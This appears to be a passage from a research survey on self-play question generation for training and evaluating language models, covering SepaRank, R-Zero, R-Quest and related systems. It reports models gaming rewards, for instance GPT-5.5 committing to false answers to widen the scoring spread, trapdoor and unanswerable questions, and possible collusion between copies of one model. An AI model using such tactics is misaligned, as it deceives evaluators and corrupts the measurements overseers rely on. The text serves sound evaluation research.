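Changing the validator also changed the rankings in the Humanity's Last Exam test. Four of the five answering models ranked first under at least one validator, and Nie and colleagues caution against building leaderboards from validators alone. The rankings in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking barely changed with a different judge, perhaps because a specific claim is easier to judge than a whole answer. But the substitute judges decided only a few disputes among models with very different abilities, whereas UQ's validators judged every answer.

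Simple validators also tended to overrate answers from their own model and from other models by the same developer. Critique-Resilient Benchmarking excludes the two models in a dispute from the panel, but not other models from the same developers, and three of its eight models come from OpenAI.

The *FrontierMath* collection of open problems, from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes only problems whose solutions a program can check, so it doesn't need model judges. This makes the verdicts more reliable but again narrows the range of problems covered.

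## Questions that exploit what the answerer cannot know

A question can be an unfair test even when a program checks every solution. The question writer may have the right answer only because it has secret information, or because it started from the solution and built the problem backwards. Such a question can be consistent, unambiguous and correctly marked, and the answerer still fails for a reason that has little to do with its ability.

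| Kind of question | Example | How the writer wins | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | "What number am I thinking of?" | Only the writer has the answer | Hypothetical in this form, but models have asked about their own hidden answers |
| Trapdoor | "What are the prime factors of this 600-digit number?" | The writer chose the factors and multiplied them | Hypothetical |
| Identity | "Does your player name contain the letter *a*?" | The true answer differs from reader to reader | Observed |
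| Length | "Are all 40 of these statements true?" | Each extra part is another chance to slip | Hypothetical |
| False reference answer | "Does 2 + 2 equal 4?", marked "no" | The writer misreports the answer | Observed |

All the observed cases come from games between prompted models, not from training.

### A checkable answer is not enough

Suppose the question writer multiplies the primes 61 and 131 and asks for the prime factors of 7,991. The reference answer is correct and unique, and anyone can check it with one multiplication. An answerer that tries dividing by each prime in order finds 61 on the eighteenth try, so at this size the question is a reasonable arithmetic exercise.

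With two ten-digit primes, the writer still does one multiplication, but the same method takes the answerer more than 50 million divisions. Better methods exist, but with enough digits, factoring becomes impractical for every known method on ordinary computers. The writer couldn't factor the number either if it saw only the product. The writer still earns the full reward under SAGE's rule, which requires the writer to be right and the opponent to be wrong. The Token Games' requirement that the writer show a solution doesn't prevent this, because the writer already has the two primes.

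*Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more extreme version. In this game, the answerer sees two programs and must find an input on which they behave differently. The writer could choose a secret phrase, compute its SHA-3 hash, a fixed-length value that nobody knows how to reverse, and make the programs differ only when the input has that hash. Running both programs on the phrase would quickly confirm the solution, but finding the phrase by trial and error would take longer than the age of the universe. The models in the experiments could not run code to compute a hash, so this case is hypothetical.

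The paper's remedy is to reward a target difficulty below the maximum, so that practically unsolvable puzzles are no longer rewarded. This rules out the hash puzzle, but not a question about a secret that the answerer can guess. "Am I thinking of heads or tails?" has a solve rate of about one half, which is where R-Zero's reward peaks. A question writer could also reach the target difficulty with a trapdoor puzzle, by choosing primes just large enough that the answerer fails half of its attempts.

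### Testing the writer on its own question

Lu and colleagues check a question by having a model answer it from what the question writer retrieved. This check would reject a question that asks for a secret number, because no document contains the number. A factoring question would pass if the writer's notes included the factors, because the model could copy them.

A better test for trapdoors is to give the writer its own question in a new session, without its notes. A writer that relied on a remembered secret or on factors it had chosen would usually fail to answer it too.

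In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025), six models set each other short programs for up to 50 rounds, and each model must choose the program's output from several options. A computer runs the program to find the right option, so the model that wrote it can't declare the answer itself. That model must also attempt its own question. Each model answers repeatedly, with the options reshuffled, until the estimate of its accuracy is stable.

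The study by Gould and colleagues kept a question only if the model that wrote it answered it correctly more than 55% of the time. None of Claude Haiku 3.5's questions passed, and four of the other five models did best on their own questions. Gould and colleagues take this as evidence that models can write questions that favour themselves. But the filter must produce some of this pattern, because any model will look good on questions selected for its own success. Applying the same filter to questions that a model didn't write would show how much of the pattern comes from the filter.

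It isn't necessarily unfair for a model to set questions that favour itself. A model that is good at tracing loops and asks about them has found a real difference in ability. The models made little strategic use of the game's history, and giving them more of it barely changed the rankings. Later models, playing a game with different rules, used the history much more.

### Paying for disagreement

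Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale*, try to make secrets worthless by paying the writer for disagreement among several answerers. In their game, SepaRank, the writer asks a yes-or-no question and privately commits to an answer. Each answerer reports the probability that the answer is yes. The scores are:

writer's reward = 4 × variance of the reported probabilities

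answerer's loss = (reported probability − outcome)²

The answerer's loss is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. The outcome is 1 if the writer committed to yes and 0 if it committed to no. An answerer minimises its expected loss by reporting its actual estimate of the probability. Multiplying by 4 puts the writer's reward between 0 and 1.

The table works through three cases with five answerers.

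| Question | Reported probabilities of yes | Writer's reward | Answerers' losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Am I thinking of heads?" | 0.5 from all five | 0 | 0.25 each |
| A hard question whose true answer is yes | 0.9 from three strong answerers, 0.3 from two weak ones | 0.35 | 0.01 for the strong, 0.49 for the weak |
| The same question, but the writer commits to no | The same | 0.35 | 0.81 for the strong, 0.09 for the weak |

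Asking about the secret coin earns nothing because the answerers all give the same probability. A large trapdoor fails for the same reason. If none of the answerers can factor the number, they should all give about the same probability that its smaller prime factor ends in 1.

This defence assumes that answerers know when they are guessing. Han and colleagues argue that sufficiently capable models will, but the models they tested included GPT-4o-mini, which favoured the wrong answer 40% of the time while remaining confident. Its average loss was 0.388, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 0.5. If four answerers say 0.5 about the secret coin and an overconfident fifth says 0.9, the writer earns 0.10. A pointless question can therefore earn more than Claude Opus 4.8's programs did on average, which was 0.086.

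The last row of the table shows a bigger weakness. The writer's reward doesn't depend on whether its commitment is true, so there is no penalty for a false one. A false commitment may even help the writer, because a model's total score combines its results as a writer and as an answerer, both measured relative to the other models. The answerers that got the question right lose the most from a false commitment, and they are often the writer's closest competitors.

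### What the models did

The main experiment involved 11 models from five developers. Han and colleagues ran ten games of 20 rounds in which the models submitted Python programs that return 0 or 1, and another ten in which they wrote questions in ordinary language. In each round, every model wrote one question and a sample of five others answered it, for a total of up to 2,200 questions in each version.

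In the program games, 87% of the commitments matched what the program returned, and this share didn't change as the games went on. Writers earned 2.4 times as much reward for false commitments as for true ones. GPT-5.5, which finished first, also had the highest share of false commitments, at 41%. One of its programs relied on the fact that in Python, the special value NaN ("not a number") isn't equal to itself, but a list containing it is. GPT-5.5 committed to the right answer in one game and the wrong one in another.

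The 2.4 figure doesn't prove that lying caused the higher reward. Answerers reply before they learn the commitment, so a lie can't widen the spread on its own question. If every model wrote its full 200 programs, GPT-5.5 made nearly 30% of the false commitments, and a good writer would earn more than average anyway. Some false commitments may also be mistakes, and a model that misjudges its own program has probably written a tricky one, which would also divide the answerers.

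Lying can still raise the writer's score over several rounds, because the models see the results of earlier rounds. Suppose a program plainly returns 1. Three trusting answerers report 0.95, and two that have seen the same kind of program with a false commitment report 0.5. The writer scores 0.19 even though all five understood the question.

Opus 4.8 did the opposite. It commented 92% of its programs and explained the computation as it went along in 70%, and 97.5% of its commitments were true. It had the third-lowest loss as an answerer but came only fifth overall because its programs were so easy to follow.

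### Predicting the writer instead of the fact

Han and colleagues also ran games in which the models played under pseudonyms, could reason before answering, and knew which player had written each question. One player, "Erin", asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no". Qwen 3.7-Max concluded that Erin was unpredictable and reported a probability of 0.5, which guarantees a loss of 0.25 whichever answer Erin had committed to. If every answerer did this, Erin would earn nothing.

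Other answerers used a pattern in the asker's earlier answers. "Dave" had asked whether the current year was 2025 and later whether it was 2026, and committed to yes as the answer both times. When the 2025 question came up again, Kimi K2.7 reported a probability of 1 because Dave always said yes. The forecast was sensible, but it would have been the same for any year.

Identity questions have a similar effect. One writer asked whether the reader's player name was among five listed names. If two of the five answerers are on the list and all five answer truthfully about themselves, they report 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the writer earns 0.96. Some answerers will be marked wrong despite being right about their own names, because the writer has committed to a single answer. GPT-5.5 avoided this by noticing that the player "Judy" seemed to commit to whatever was true of Judy.

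Erin even asked a question that no commitment could answer correctly. The question was whether exactly one of two statements was true: that 2 + 2 = 5, and that Erin had committed to "no" on this question. Since 2 + 2 = 5 is false, the correct answer is the opposite of whatever Erin committed to. SepaRank allows such questions because it doesn't require that anyone be able to establish the answer.

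### Does SepaRank work without a judge?

In SepaRank, the writer of each question supplies the outcome needed to calculate the answerers' losses. In effect, the writer judges its own question, and it isn't penalized for judging wrongly. Han and colleagues say that their protocols support "judge-free adjudication", which is true in the sense that SepaRank uses no person or third model to settle disputes and the writer's reward doesn't require a correct answer.

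In the program games, this would be easy to fix. The system already runs each program twice to check that the result is consistent, so it could use that result as the outcome. Answerers would then have no reason to predict lies. Questions in ordinary language can't be checked this way, although a method without a judge would be most valuable for them.

How serious this is depends on what the score is meant to measure. Han and colleagues argue that to separate a group of models, a model must understand what the others can do and intend, and they regard this understanding as part of intelligence. On that view, a model deserves credit for spotting Dave's habit. But a score that also rewards predicting or practising deception is less useful to somebody who wants to know whether a model can reason about programs.

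SepaRank's rankings agree with those from other tests. Their rank correlation was 0.94 with an average of other benchmarks, 0.90 with Humanity's Last Exam, 0.70 with AIME and 0.61 with GSM-Symbolic, a test of school mathematics with varied names and numbers. The rankings from the program and ordinary-language versions had a correlation of 0.93 with each other. But with only 11 models, when the observed correlation is 0.90, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.97. The models also ranged from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.5, so a method could score well just by separating old models from new ones.

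The evidence about closely matched models is weaker. GPT-5.5 finished clearly ahead of GPT-5.4 in the program games, with 12.9 points against 9.7, but the ordinary-language games showed no clear difference between them. To save money, the researchers ran all models with as little reasoning as possible. They suspect this explains the poor results of Kimi K2.7 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which both did better when allowed to reason. They also acknowledge that ten games per version leave wide margins of error. In the ordinary-language games, the share of questions that duplicated earlier ones rose from 3% in the first five rounds to 20% in the last five, so the later rounds added less new evidence than their number suggests.

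### Making a question longer

A writer could also widen the spread by combining many small questions into one. Suppose half the answerers are strong and 99% sure of each of several true statements, and the other half are weak and 95% sure. If the writer asks about one statement, its reward is only 0.0016. If it asks whether 40 such statements are all true, and the doubts are independent, the strong answerers should report 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67, and the weak ones 0.95⁴⁰, or about 0.13, which raises the reward to 0.29.

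Combining questions in this way produces nearly the largest possible spread only if the strong answerers' doubts are tiny compared with the weak ones'. Han and colleagues say it can do so from any small difference, but in the example the reward stops rising at around 40 statements, and with 400 both groups would report a probability close to zero. The researchers never saw a model use the tactic.

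They also defend it as a potentially legitimate way to write a harder question, since getting every part right can require more knowledge or reasoning. That is reasonable if answerers have enough tokens to address every part, but in their experiments writers could produce up to 100,000 tokens and answerers only 8,192. Under those limits, a model might fail a long question because it ran out of space, even if it understood the parts.

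Fixing the size of the question would help. *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (2026) does this for mixed-integer linear programs, which are optimisation problems where some of the quantities must be whole numbers. The prompt sets the type and size of the problem, and the writer's reward depends on how much searching a conventional solving program has to do. The writer therefore has to get its reward through the structure of the problem. The solving program's settings are also fixed, so search effort can be compared across problems.

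### Do trained writers learn these tricks?

Training could make an unfair question common if one appeared and earned a high reward. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that training increases the share of invalid questions. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) adds a verifier to keep out invalid problems, but a verifier that checks only validity and correctness would accept a question that asks for the factors of the product of two large primes.

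In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained one small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, both to write open-ended requests and to answer them. A reward model scored each answer, and the request writer received a higher reward when the average score was lower. In some runs, the game eventually degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense". In their example, the answerer learned to reply to most requests in Python because the reward model scored those replies highly.

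The requests that Kuba and colleagues print are more suggestive. After 500 iterations, the writer generated a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it generated a request for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank, and after 1,500, one for a new programming language combining Python and Haskell in under 1,000 characters. The writer's instructions ruled out requests that a language model cannot carry out, so the submarine may be an early sign that it was learning to generate impossible requests. Three examples can't establish a trend, and Kuba and colleagues don't report how many requests were feasible.

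The training uses two safeguards. A penalty for moving too far from the original model's outputs discourages the writer from producing meaningless text. The original model also rates each exchange from 0 to 7, and this score is added to the rewards of both roles. Two of the points are for a clear request and five are for the response, so the writer no longer gains from every failure. But the submarine request is perfectly clear, so the writer would lose points only if the rating model detected that the proposed design wouldn't work.

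The quality score made little difference when training began with the original model. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the trained model beat the original 40.6% of the time with the score and 40.1% without it. The score made more difference for a model that had already had ordinary reinforcement learning and started with a win rate of 40.9%. Further self-play raised that rate to 43.1% with the score and lowered it to 40.0% without it, a difference of about 25 of the test's 805 prompts. Kuba and colleagues say that the score allowed training to continue effectively indefinitely, but these results measure the model's responses and don't show whether its requests became fairer.

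### Signals between copies of one model

When the same model writes and answers the questions, the writer could in principle pass hints to the answerer. Chen and colleagues train both roles on one set of weights. *Evolve on Graph* (2026) does the same with a model that writes and answers questions about a network of linked facts. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) keeps separate weights for the two roles, which makes it harder for a shared code to develop during training but may not remove habits that both models had at the start.

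SepaRank's reward can give a writer a reason to help one of the answerers, unlike a reward that gives credit only for failures. Suppose a writer asks "Am I thinking of heads?" and a copy of it is among the five answerers. If the model always picks heads, the copy can report a probability of 1 while the others report 0.5. The copy's loss falls from 0.25 to 0, and the writer earns 0.16 instead of nothing. The two copies don't need to coordinate, because they share a preference for heads. The question would also pass the test in which the writer answers its own question in a new session, because the writer would guess heads again.

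*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) proves a related result about the Brier score. If the outcome is a fair coin toss, a forecaster does best by reporting 0.5, for an expected loss of 0.25. If the forecaster can raise the probability of the outcome to 0.6, it can report 0.6 and reduce its expected loss to 0.24. The result applies to a writer and a copy that act together, because the writer sets the outcome and the copy makes the forecast. It doesn't apply directly to an answerer in SepaRank, because the answerer doesn't choose the outcome.

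None of these studies reports a hidden signal in a question-and-answer game. The nearest evidence comes from a bluffing game in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), where two players could accept a secret tool for working together. With one such tool, the rate at which the pair challenged other players' claims fell from 98% to 31%, and their mean score rose from 10.3 to 31.8. A comparison group without the tool hardly changed. This shows models may collude when offered the means, but not that they would invent a code in the wording of a question.

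SepaRank's existing records could provide a more direct test, because its 11 models came from only five developers. Some questions, like the one about the secret coin, can't be answered from knowledge. If a model predicts another model's commitments on these questions better when both come from the same developer, the two share something other than ability.

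## Repetition and collapse when the models are trained

When models train on their own questions, a faulty question changes the models that write and answer the next ones, so errors can build up from round to round. R-Zero's results over ten rounds show how severe this buildup can become.

### One round of R-Zero

R-Zero trains its two models in turn. With the settings that Li and colleagues used, one round goes as follows:

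1. The answerer's weights stay fixed while the question writer trains for five updates. For each update, the writer produces about 2,000 questions and the answerer attempts each one ten times. The writer earns most when about half of the attempts agree, and loses some reward for repetition.
2. The updated writer generates 10,000 new questions.
3. The answerer attempts each of these ten times. A filter keeps the question if between three and eight attempts agree on the most common answer.
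4. That answer becomes the label.
5. The answerer trains on these questions for 15 updates. An attempt earns 0.9 for matching the label and 0.1 for using the required format.

The next round starts from both updated models, so a mistake that most of the answerer's attempts share gets even more votes.

Li and colleagues ran this loop on Qwen3-4B-Base. The model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.17 to 49.10 by round three, then fell to 34.60 by round ten, 11.57 points below where it started. The four-billion-parameter model in the original R-Zero study also stopped improving after round three, but the two studies share authors, so this isn't an independent replication.

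The peak is almost the same as in the original study (49.07), but the gain is 2.93 points instead of 6.49 because the untrained model scored higher. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Li and colleagues recorded 88.63% for the untrained model, whereas Yu and colleagues, who also ran R-Zero themselves, recorded 72.6%. Both groups measured more than 90% after R-Zero training. Some of R-Zero's early gain may therefore have come from the model learning to give answers in a form that the marking accepted.

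The share of valid questions recovered slightly between rounds five and ten, but by then almost none of the valid questions had correct labels. Invalid questions therefore can't fully explain the later fall.

### Different words, same exercise

R-Zero's questions also became repetitive. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol group 200 questions from the filtered pool in round five by mathematical setup and task. The three largest groups contained 59.5% of the sample. In a related measurement, the share in the five largest groups rose from 17.0% in round one to 69.0% in round five.

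R-Zero does penalize repetition, but the penalty depends on wording. It groups questions using BLEU, a score for shared word sequences, and, like G-Zero, subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward. The baker's question requires the same calculation as "A florist has 48 tulips. She gives away half before lunch and a third of the rest after it. How many remain?" But the two questions share almost no phrases, so BLEU would put them in different groups.

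In the round-five sample, BLEU split the largest question type into 22 groups. Suppose a type makes up 20% of a batch. Each of its questions would lose 0.20 if they were all in one group, but only about 0.009 if they were spread evenly over 22. That smaller loss is negligible next to a difficulty reward of up to 1.

A count of distinct word pairs can also overstate variety, because longer texts tend to contain more of them. Yu and colleagues used two-word sequences to measure the variety of R-Zero's questions. The score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps, then rose again as the questions became much longer.

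Yu and colleagues argue that R-Zero's questions got harder mainly because they got longer, and call this reward exploitation. The questions clearly got longer, but it is less clear that this made them harder. Yu and colleagues measured difficulty as the share of questions that Qwen3-8B-Base answered differently from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so invalid questions could also have raised the measured difficulty. Shortening the questions without changing the mathematics would test the effect of length directly.

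### What repetition does to a test set

A test set with this much repetition covers much less than its size suggests. Suppose the three common types in the 200-question sample have about 40 questions each. A model that lacks the method for one of them loses about 20 points. A model that lacks the methods for 20 rarer types, with one question each, loses only 10 points, so it scores higher despite having far more gaps.

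The usual margin of error is also too small, because it treats the 200 questions as independent. If a model has an even chance on every question, the standard error is about 3.5 points. If it instead gets each common type either entirely right or entirely wrong, with equal probability, the standard error is about 17 points. Generating more questions with the same writer doesn't help much, since about 1,190 of 2,000 questions would be of the same three types.

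Fior's thirty cubic equations had the same weakness, though he chose to stick to one subject, while R-Zero's writer drifted into repeating itself. Repetition is easier to fix in a test set than in training, because someone building a test can group the finished questions by task and keep a few from each group. In training, the repeated questions have already changed the answerer, and the writer is still rewarded for producing more of them.

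### R-Quest's two checks

Li and colleagues' system, R-Quest, checks both validity and repetition while the writer trains. Before self-play begins, it teaches the answerer to return the word INVALID for a faulty question, using the 2,240 questions labelled by GPT-5.6 Sol, which also supplied the reference answers for the valid ones. R-Quest needs no stronger model after that.

In this first stage, the answerer earns 1 for answering correctly or rejecting an invalid question, −0.5 for rejecting a valid question, and usually 0 otherwise. The penalty is meant to discourage rejecting questions just because they are hard, but it is rather weak for this data. Of the 1,943 training questions, 1,141 were invalid, so a model that rejected everything would average 0.38. A model that never rejected anything would have to solve 92% of the valid questions to match that average.

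The results suggest that R-Quest's answerer rejects too many valid questions. After ten rounds, it rejected 86.36% of the invalid questions in a held-out set of 297. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on valid and invalid questions, was 72.93%. Together these figures imply that it accepted only 59.5% of the valid questions, or 72 of 121. If the 49 it rejected were mostly hard, a test set built with this check would lose many of its best questions.

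During self-play, the answerer gives nine responses to each new question. If more than half are INVALID, the writer's reward is negative, down to −0.5 when all nine are. Otherwise, the answerer makes ten fresh attempts, and the writer earns a reward with the same shape as R-Zero's. The writer can still get the maximum reward for an ambiguous question, for example if four of the nine responses reject it and the ten later attempts split evenly between two readings.

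The second check replaces BLEU with a frozen copy of the original base model, which classifies whether two questions are variations of one exercise. Comparing every pair in a batch of 2,048 would take about 2.1 million judgements, so R-Quest compares each question with eight others chosen at random, which takes about 16,000. It removes the writer's difficulty reward if any of the eight match.

If a share p of the other questions has the same type, the probability that a question passes is about (1 − p)⁸.

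| Share of the batch | Questions of that type | Chance that each one passes | Expected number that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 205 | 0.9⁸ = 43% | 88 |
| 30% | 614 | 0.7⁸ = 6% | 35 |

Under R-Quest, the number of questions of one type that earn a reward is highest when that type makes up about 11% of the batch. Past that share the number falls, and writing three times as many questions of the type cuts it by more than half. R-Zero's penalty would be much gentler, even if it grouped similar questions perfectly. For a type that makes up 30% of the batch, R-Zero would subtract 0.3, leaving a question of ideal difficulty with 70% of its reward. Under R-Quest, the expected reward at that share is 6% of the maximum.

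The check can suppress a common type of question as long as most comparisons are right, but mistakes can also remove original questions. If the frozen model wrongly reported a match in 5% of comparisons, about a third of entirely new questions would fail. The check also covers only the current batch, so it would miss a type that returned in every round without ever dominating one.

With eight comparisons per question, the five largest types made up 24.0% of the sample in round five. Doubling the comparisons to 16 reduced repetition further but lowered the mathematics average throughout. In round four, for example, the share of the five largest types fell from 30.0% to 16.8%. Li and colleagues suggest that the stricter check also blocked harder variants of familiar exercises. That is a good reason to use a looser check in training, but the stricter one might be better for a test set, where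 coverage matters more.

### How well R-Quest lasts

R-Quest avoided the collapse. Its average was above R-Zero's best score in each of the ten rounds and reached 51.92 in the last, 17.32 points ahead of R-Zero in that round. But it had already reached 51.64 within the first five rounds, so the next five added only 0.28 points.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system. The table gives each version's best average from five rounds.

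| Version | Mathematics | Programming | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full R-Quest | 51.64 | 62.69 | 32.75 |
| No comparisons between questions | 51.02 | 61.98 | 31.80 |
| No validity check | 50.27 | 61.28 | 31.53 |
| Validity check by a frozen judge | 49.93 | 61.85 | 32.39 |
| R-Zero, with neither | 49.10 | 59.27 | 31.21 |

Both checks seem to help, although most of the differences are small. The oddest result is that the frozen judge did slightly worse in mathematics than no validity check, but slightly better on the other two measures. A judge that never improves may become easier for the writer to satisfy, but gaps of less than a point could also be noise.

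The effects of removing the two checks differed more over ten rounds. The model's performance collapsed in the later rounds without the validity check, but declined more mildly without the comparisons and stayed better than the untrained model's. Repetition therefore seems to slow learning, while invalid questions do more to reverse it.

R-Quest still produced many wrong labels. In round ten, GPT-5.6 Sol confirmed the majority-vote label as correct for only 54.69% of the valid questions. This is far better than R-Zero's 2.06% and was evidently good enough to keep training stable, but it is far too low for a test set, because correct answers to almost half of the valid questions could be marked wrong. Anyone using R-Quest's questions for evaluation would need reference answers from another source.

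### Removing the data gate

Most attempts to prevent collapse adjust the rewards. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the data gate, which controls which questions enter training, matters more. The paper tests this with a loop modelled on Absolute Zero, in which Qwen3-4B-Base writes a Python program and an input for it, then predicts the output. The gate admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice.

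The experiment varied the writer's reward, the answerer's reward and the gate. The writer always earned more when the answerer did badly, with answers judged against either the program's true output or the output the writer had claimed. The answerer made 16 attempts at each question and was rewarded either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its other attempts.

Pu and colleagues ran seven of the eight possible combinations, and repeated them with a small artificial language for integer arithmetic, in which every expression that runs successfully has exactly one answer. The untrained model scored about 14% on the Python task and 53% on the artificial-language task.

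| Gate | Writer's reward uses | Answerer's reward uses | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | True output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Claimed output | True output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

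On the Python task, every run with the gate improved and every run without it fell almost to zero, regardless of the rewards. Pu and colleagues call this collapse irreversible. Their collapsed runs stayed collapsed, but they do not describe turning the gate back on to see whether a collapsed model could recover.

An answerer rewarded for agreement among its attempts can earn the full reward by answering "0" to every program. In the ungated Python runs, within about 200 steps, the attempts agreed almost completely and were almost never right. SPELL's verifier drifted for a similar reason.

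Rewarding the answerer for true outputs didn't prevent the collapse on Python, because without the gate some programs had no stable output. A program that prints a set of words, for example, may list them in a different order each time it runs. The answerer can then be marked wrong for an answer that would have been right on another run. This explains why it stopped learning, but perhaps not why its score dropped from 14% to 0.2%. An uninformative reward should have left it closer to where it started, so training may have reinforced a particular wrong habit.

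Without the gate, the answerers collapsed under every reward in the Python task, but not in the artificial language. There, only the answerers rewarded for agreement clearly fell, while those rewarded for true outputs stayed near 53% and failed to improve. Pu and colleagues explain that the artificial language can't produce ambiguous outputs, so it already does part of what the gate does.

### Why true answers for the writer can make things worse

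On the Python task without a gate, rewarding the question writer against true outputs made an answerer rewarded for agreement collapse in fewer steps, although such a reward sounds like a safeguard. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They attribute it to the writer producing clean, well-structured programs, on which the answerer's attempts can most easily converge.

The reward formula may be another cause. The writer's reward is highest when the answerer's predictions are wrong, and the answerer's is highest when its predictions agree with each other. Both therefore receive the full reward on questions to which the answerer gives the same wrong answer every time. Training then leads the writer to produce more of these questions and makes the answerer more likely to repeat its wrong answers.

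The evidence for the paradox is weak. Both Python runs ended near zero and differed only in how quickly they got there. In the artificial language, the run with the supposedly harmful writer finished higher, at 38% against 18%. Adding the gate also removed the danger on both tasks, so these results are not a reason to avoid true answers where they are available.

### A gate that leaks

Real gates let some bad questions through, so Pu and colleagues also varied the share of failed programs that the gate admitted, in the configuration where neither reward used true outputs. When the gate admitted 5% of failed programs, the gap between agreement and correctness on the training questions rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate test questions barely changed, from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% when the gate admitted 20%, but it collapsed to 0.4% at 40%.

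The average score across several kinds of task hid this collapse, a near-total loss of the skill that the game was training. At a 40% leak, the average was still 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%, and it fell below that only at a 70% leak. The gap between agreement and correctness gave a much earlier warning, but measuring it requires knowing the true answers to at least some questions.

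In the sweep, a 5% leak did almost no harm when it was present from the beginning. But in a follow-up, a model trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then with a 5% leak scored 42.0% at step 450, compared with 67.4% under the strict gate throughout. The discrepancy may be due to the timing of the leak or to large variation between runs. Repeating both experiments several times would settle which.

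Even with a perfect gate, the model eventually stopped improving. In the run with true outputs for both roles, it learned quickly for about 160 steps, while the writer supplied new problems. Learning then slowed as the answerer practised on stored problems, and stopped after about 440 steps. In the leak experiment, fewer than 1% of the writer's late proposals entered the training pool under a strict gate. Pu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difficulty requirement rather than the gate, and suggest occasionally adding outside tasks.

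Running a program twice is also an unusually reliable check. Word problems have no equivalent check, and R-Zero's answer-consistency filter lets invalid questions through more often than valid ones. R-Quest's INVALID response is meant to screen such questions, but it is far more error-prone than a Python interpreter.

### A penalty that stopped the writer

A validity check on questions can disrupt training if the writer's reward for failing it is poorly chosen. In Search Self-play, a question that fails the checks normally earns the writer a reward of zero. When Lu and colleagues changed this to −0.1, which they describe as a penalty for format errors, the share of valid questions fell towards zero and training broke down.

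The reason is that Search Self-play updates the writer with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that here multiplies each update by the reward itself and uses only one question per prompt. A reward of zero therefore leaves the writer unchanged, while a reward of −0.1 makes the failed question less likely without indicating what to write instead. The writer's outputs became more random, so more of them failed and were penalized.

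In a run without the penalty, almost none of the writer's questions passed at first, and about half did by the end. If the penalised run began the same way, nearly all of its early updates pushed the writer away from questions that had failed, without pushing it towards any alternative.

Lu and colleagues conclude that penalising the writer can destabilise self-play, but the effect probably depends on the training algorithm. Under GRPO, if every question in a group fails, each gets an advantage of zero whether the penalty for failure is 0 or 0.1. R-Quest trains its writer with GRPO and gives a reward of −1 for format errors, yet training remained stable for ten rounds.

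Meanwhile, the answerer's reward rose, because the system filled its batches with old questions as new ones ran out, and the answerer got better at those. The share of new questions that pass the gate is therefore a better sign of whether training is going well than the answerer's reward. Lu and colleagues normally clear the stored questions every ten steps, but in this experiment they kept them all. Even without the penalty, keeping all the questions lowered the final average from 48.7 to 44.4.

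### Bringing in outside material

Yu and colleagues' system, R-Few, adds 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of about 232,000 questions and answers from the web. That is roughly 2,300 or 11,600 examples. R-Few gives the writer up to five of them before it produces each question, and trains the answerer on WebInstruct examples alongside the generated questions.

Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 48.2 over nine benchmarks when trained with R-Zero, 49.9 with R-Few using 1% of the examples, and 50.7 with R-Few using 5%. The eight-billion-parameter version averaged 53.7, 55.1 and 56.7. The last figure is slightly above the 56.0 of General-Reasoner, a model trained on the whole collection. R-Few's questions also stayed stable in length and variety.

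The examples may help by steering the writer towards sensible questions, or by giving the answerer some correct answers to practise on. These results don't show which, and Yu and colleagues didn't include a model trained only on the 1% or 5% sample, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

R-Diverse and OCNR leave out human examples and try to keep the questions varied. R-Diverse has a separate seven-billion-parameter model turn each question into a program that solves it, then compares the programs. The baker and florist questions should then count as the same exercise. R-Diverse also compares new questions with those from earlier rounds, which R-Quest doesn't do. From the second round onwards, 30% of the answerer's training questions come from earlier rounds.

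OCNR trains a small detector on the answerer's internal representation of each question, the numbers the model computes while processing it. The detector learns to distinguish questions the answerer has trained on from those it hasn't, and the writer gets a bonus for questions that look new. This method needs no outside model, but it generates twice as many candidates. It also doesn't guarantee quality, because a garbled question may look very new.

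Li and colleagues implemented both methods themselves and ran them for five rounds. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the best mathematics averages were 49.57 for OCNR and 49.82 for R-Diverse, compared with 49.10 for R-Zero and 51.64 for R-Quest. On a three-billion-parameter model from another family, OCNR scored slightly below R-Zero.

| Method | What it needs | How long the test ran |
|---|---|---|
| R-Quest | 2,240 questions from an earlier R-Zero run, labelled by a stronger model | Ten rounds, or 150 answerer updates |
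| R-Few | About 2,300 or 11,600 human-labelled examples | Ten rounds, or 100 answerer updates |
| R-Diverse | A model that writes programs, another that compares them, and a store of old questions | Five rounds, or 75 answerer updates |
| OCNR | A small detector and twice as many candidate questions | Five rounds, or 75 answerer updates |

The last two rows describe the tests by Li and colleagues. The results are from each method's best round, so they can't show whether R-Diverse or OCNR prevents a later collapse. Even R-Zero scores reasonably well on this measure, because its best round came before its decline.

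A newer system uses the answerer's mistakes as a source of variety. In *Learning What to Practice*, Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) use a separate model to compare an attempt that disagrees with the majority-vote label to one that agrees. The model records where the reasoning first differs, and the writer then produces new questions aimed at that error. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the system averaged 53.5 over nine benchmarks, compared with 47.9 for R-Zero.

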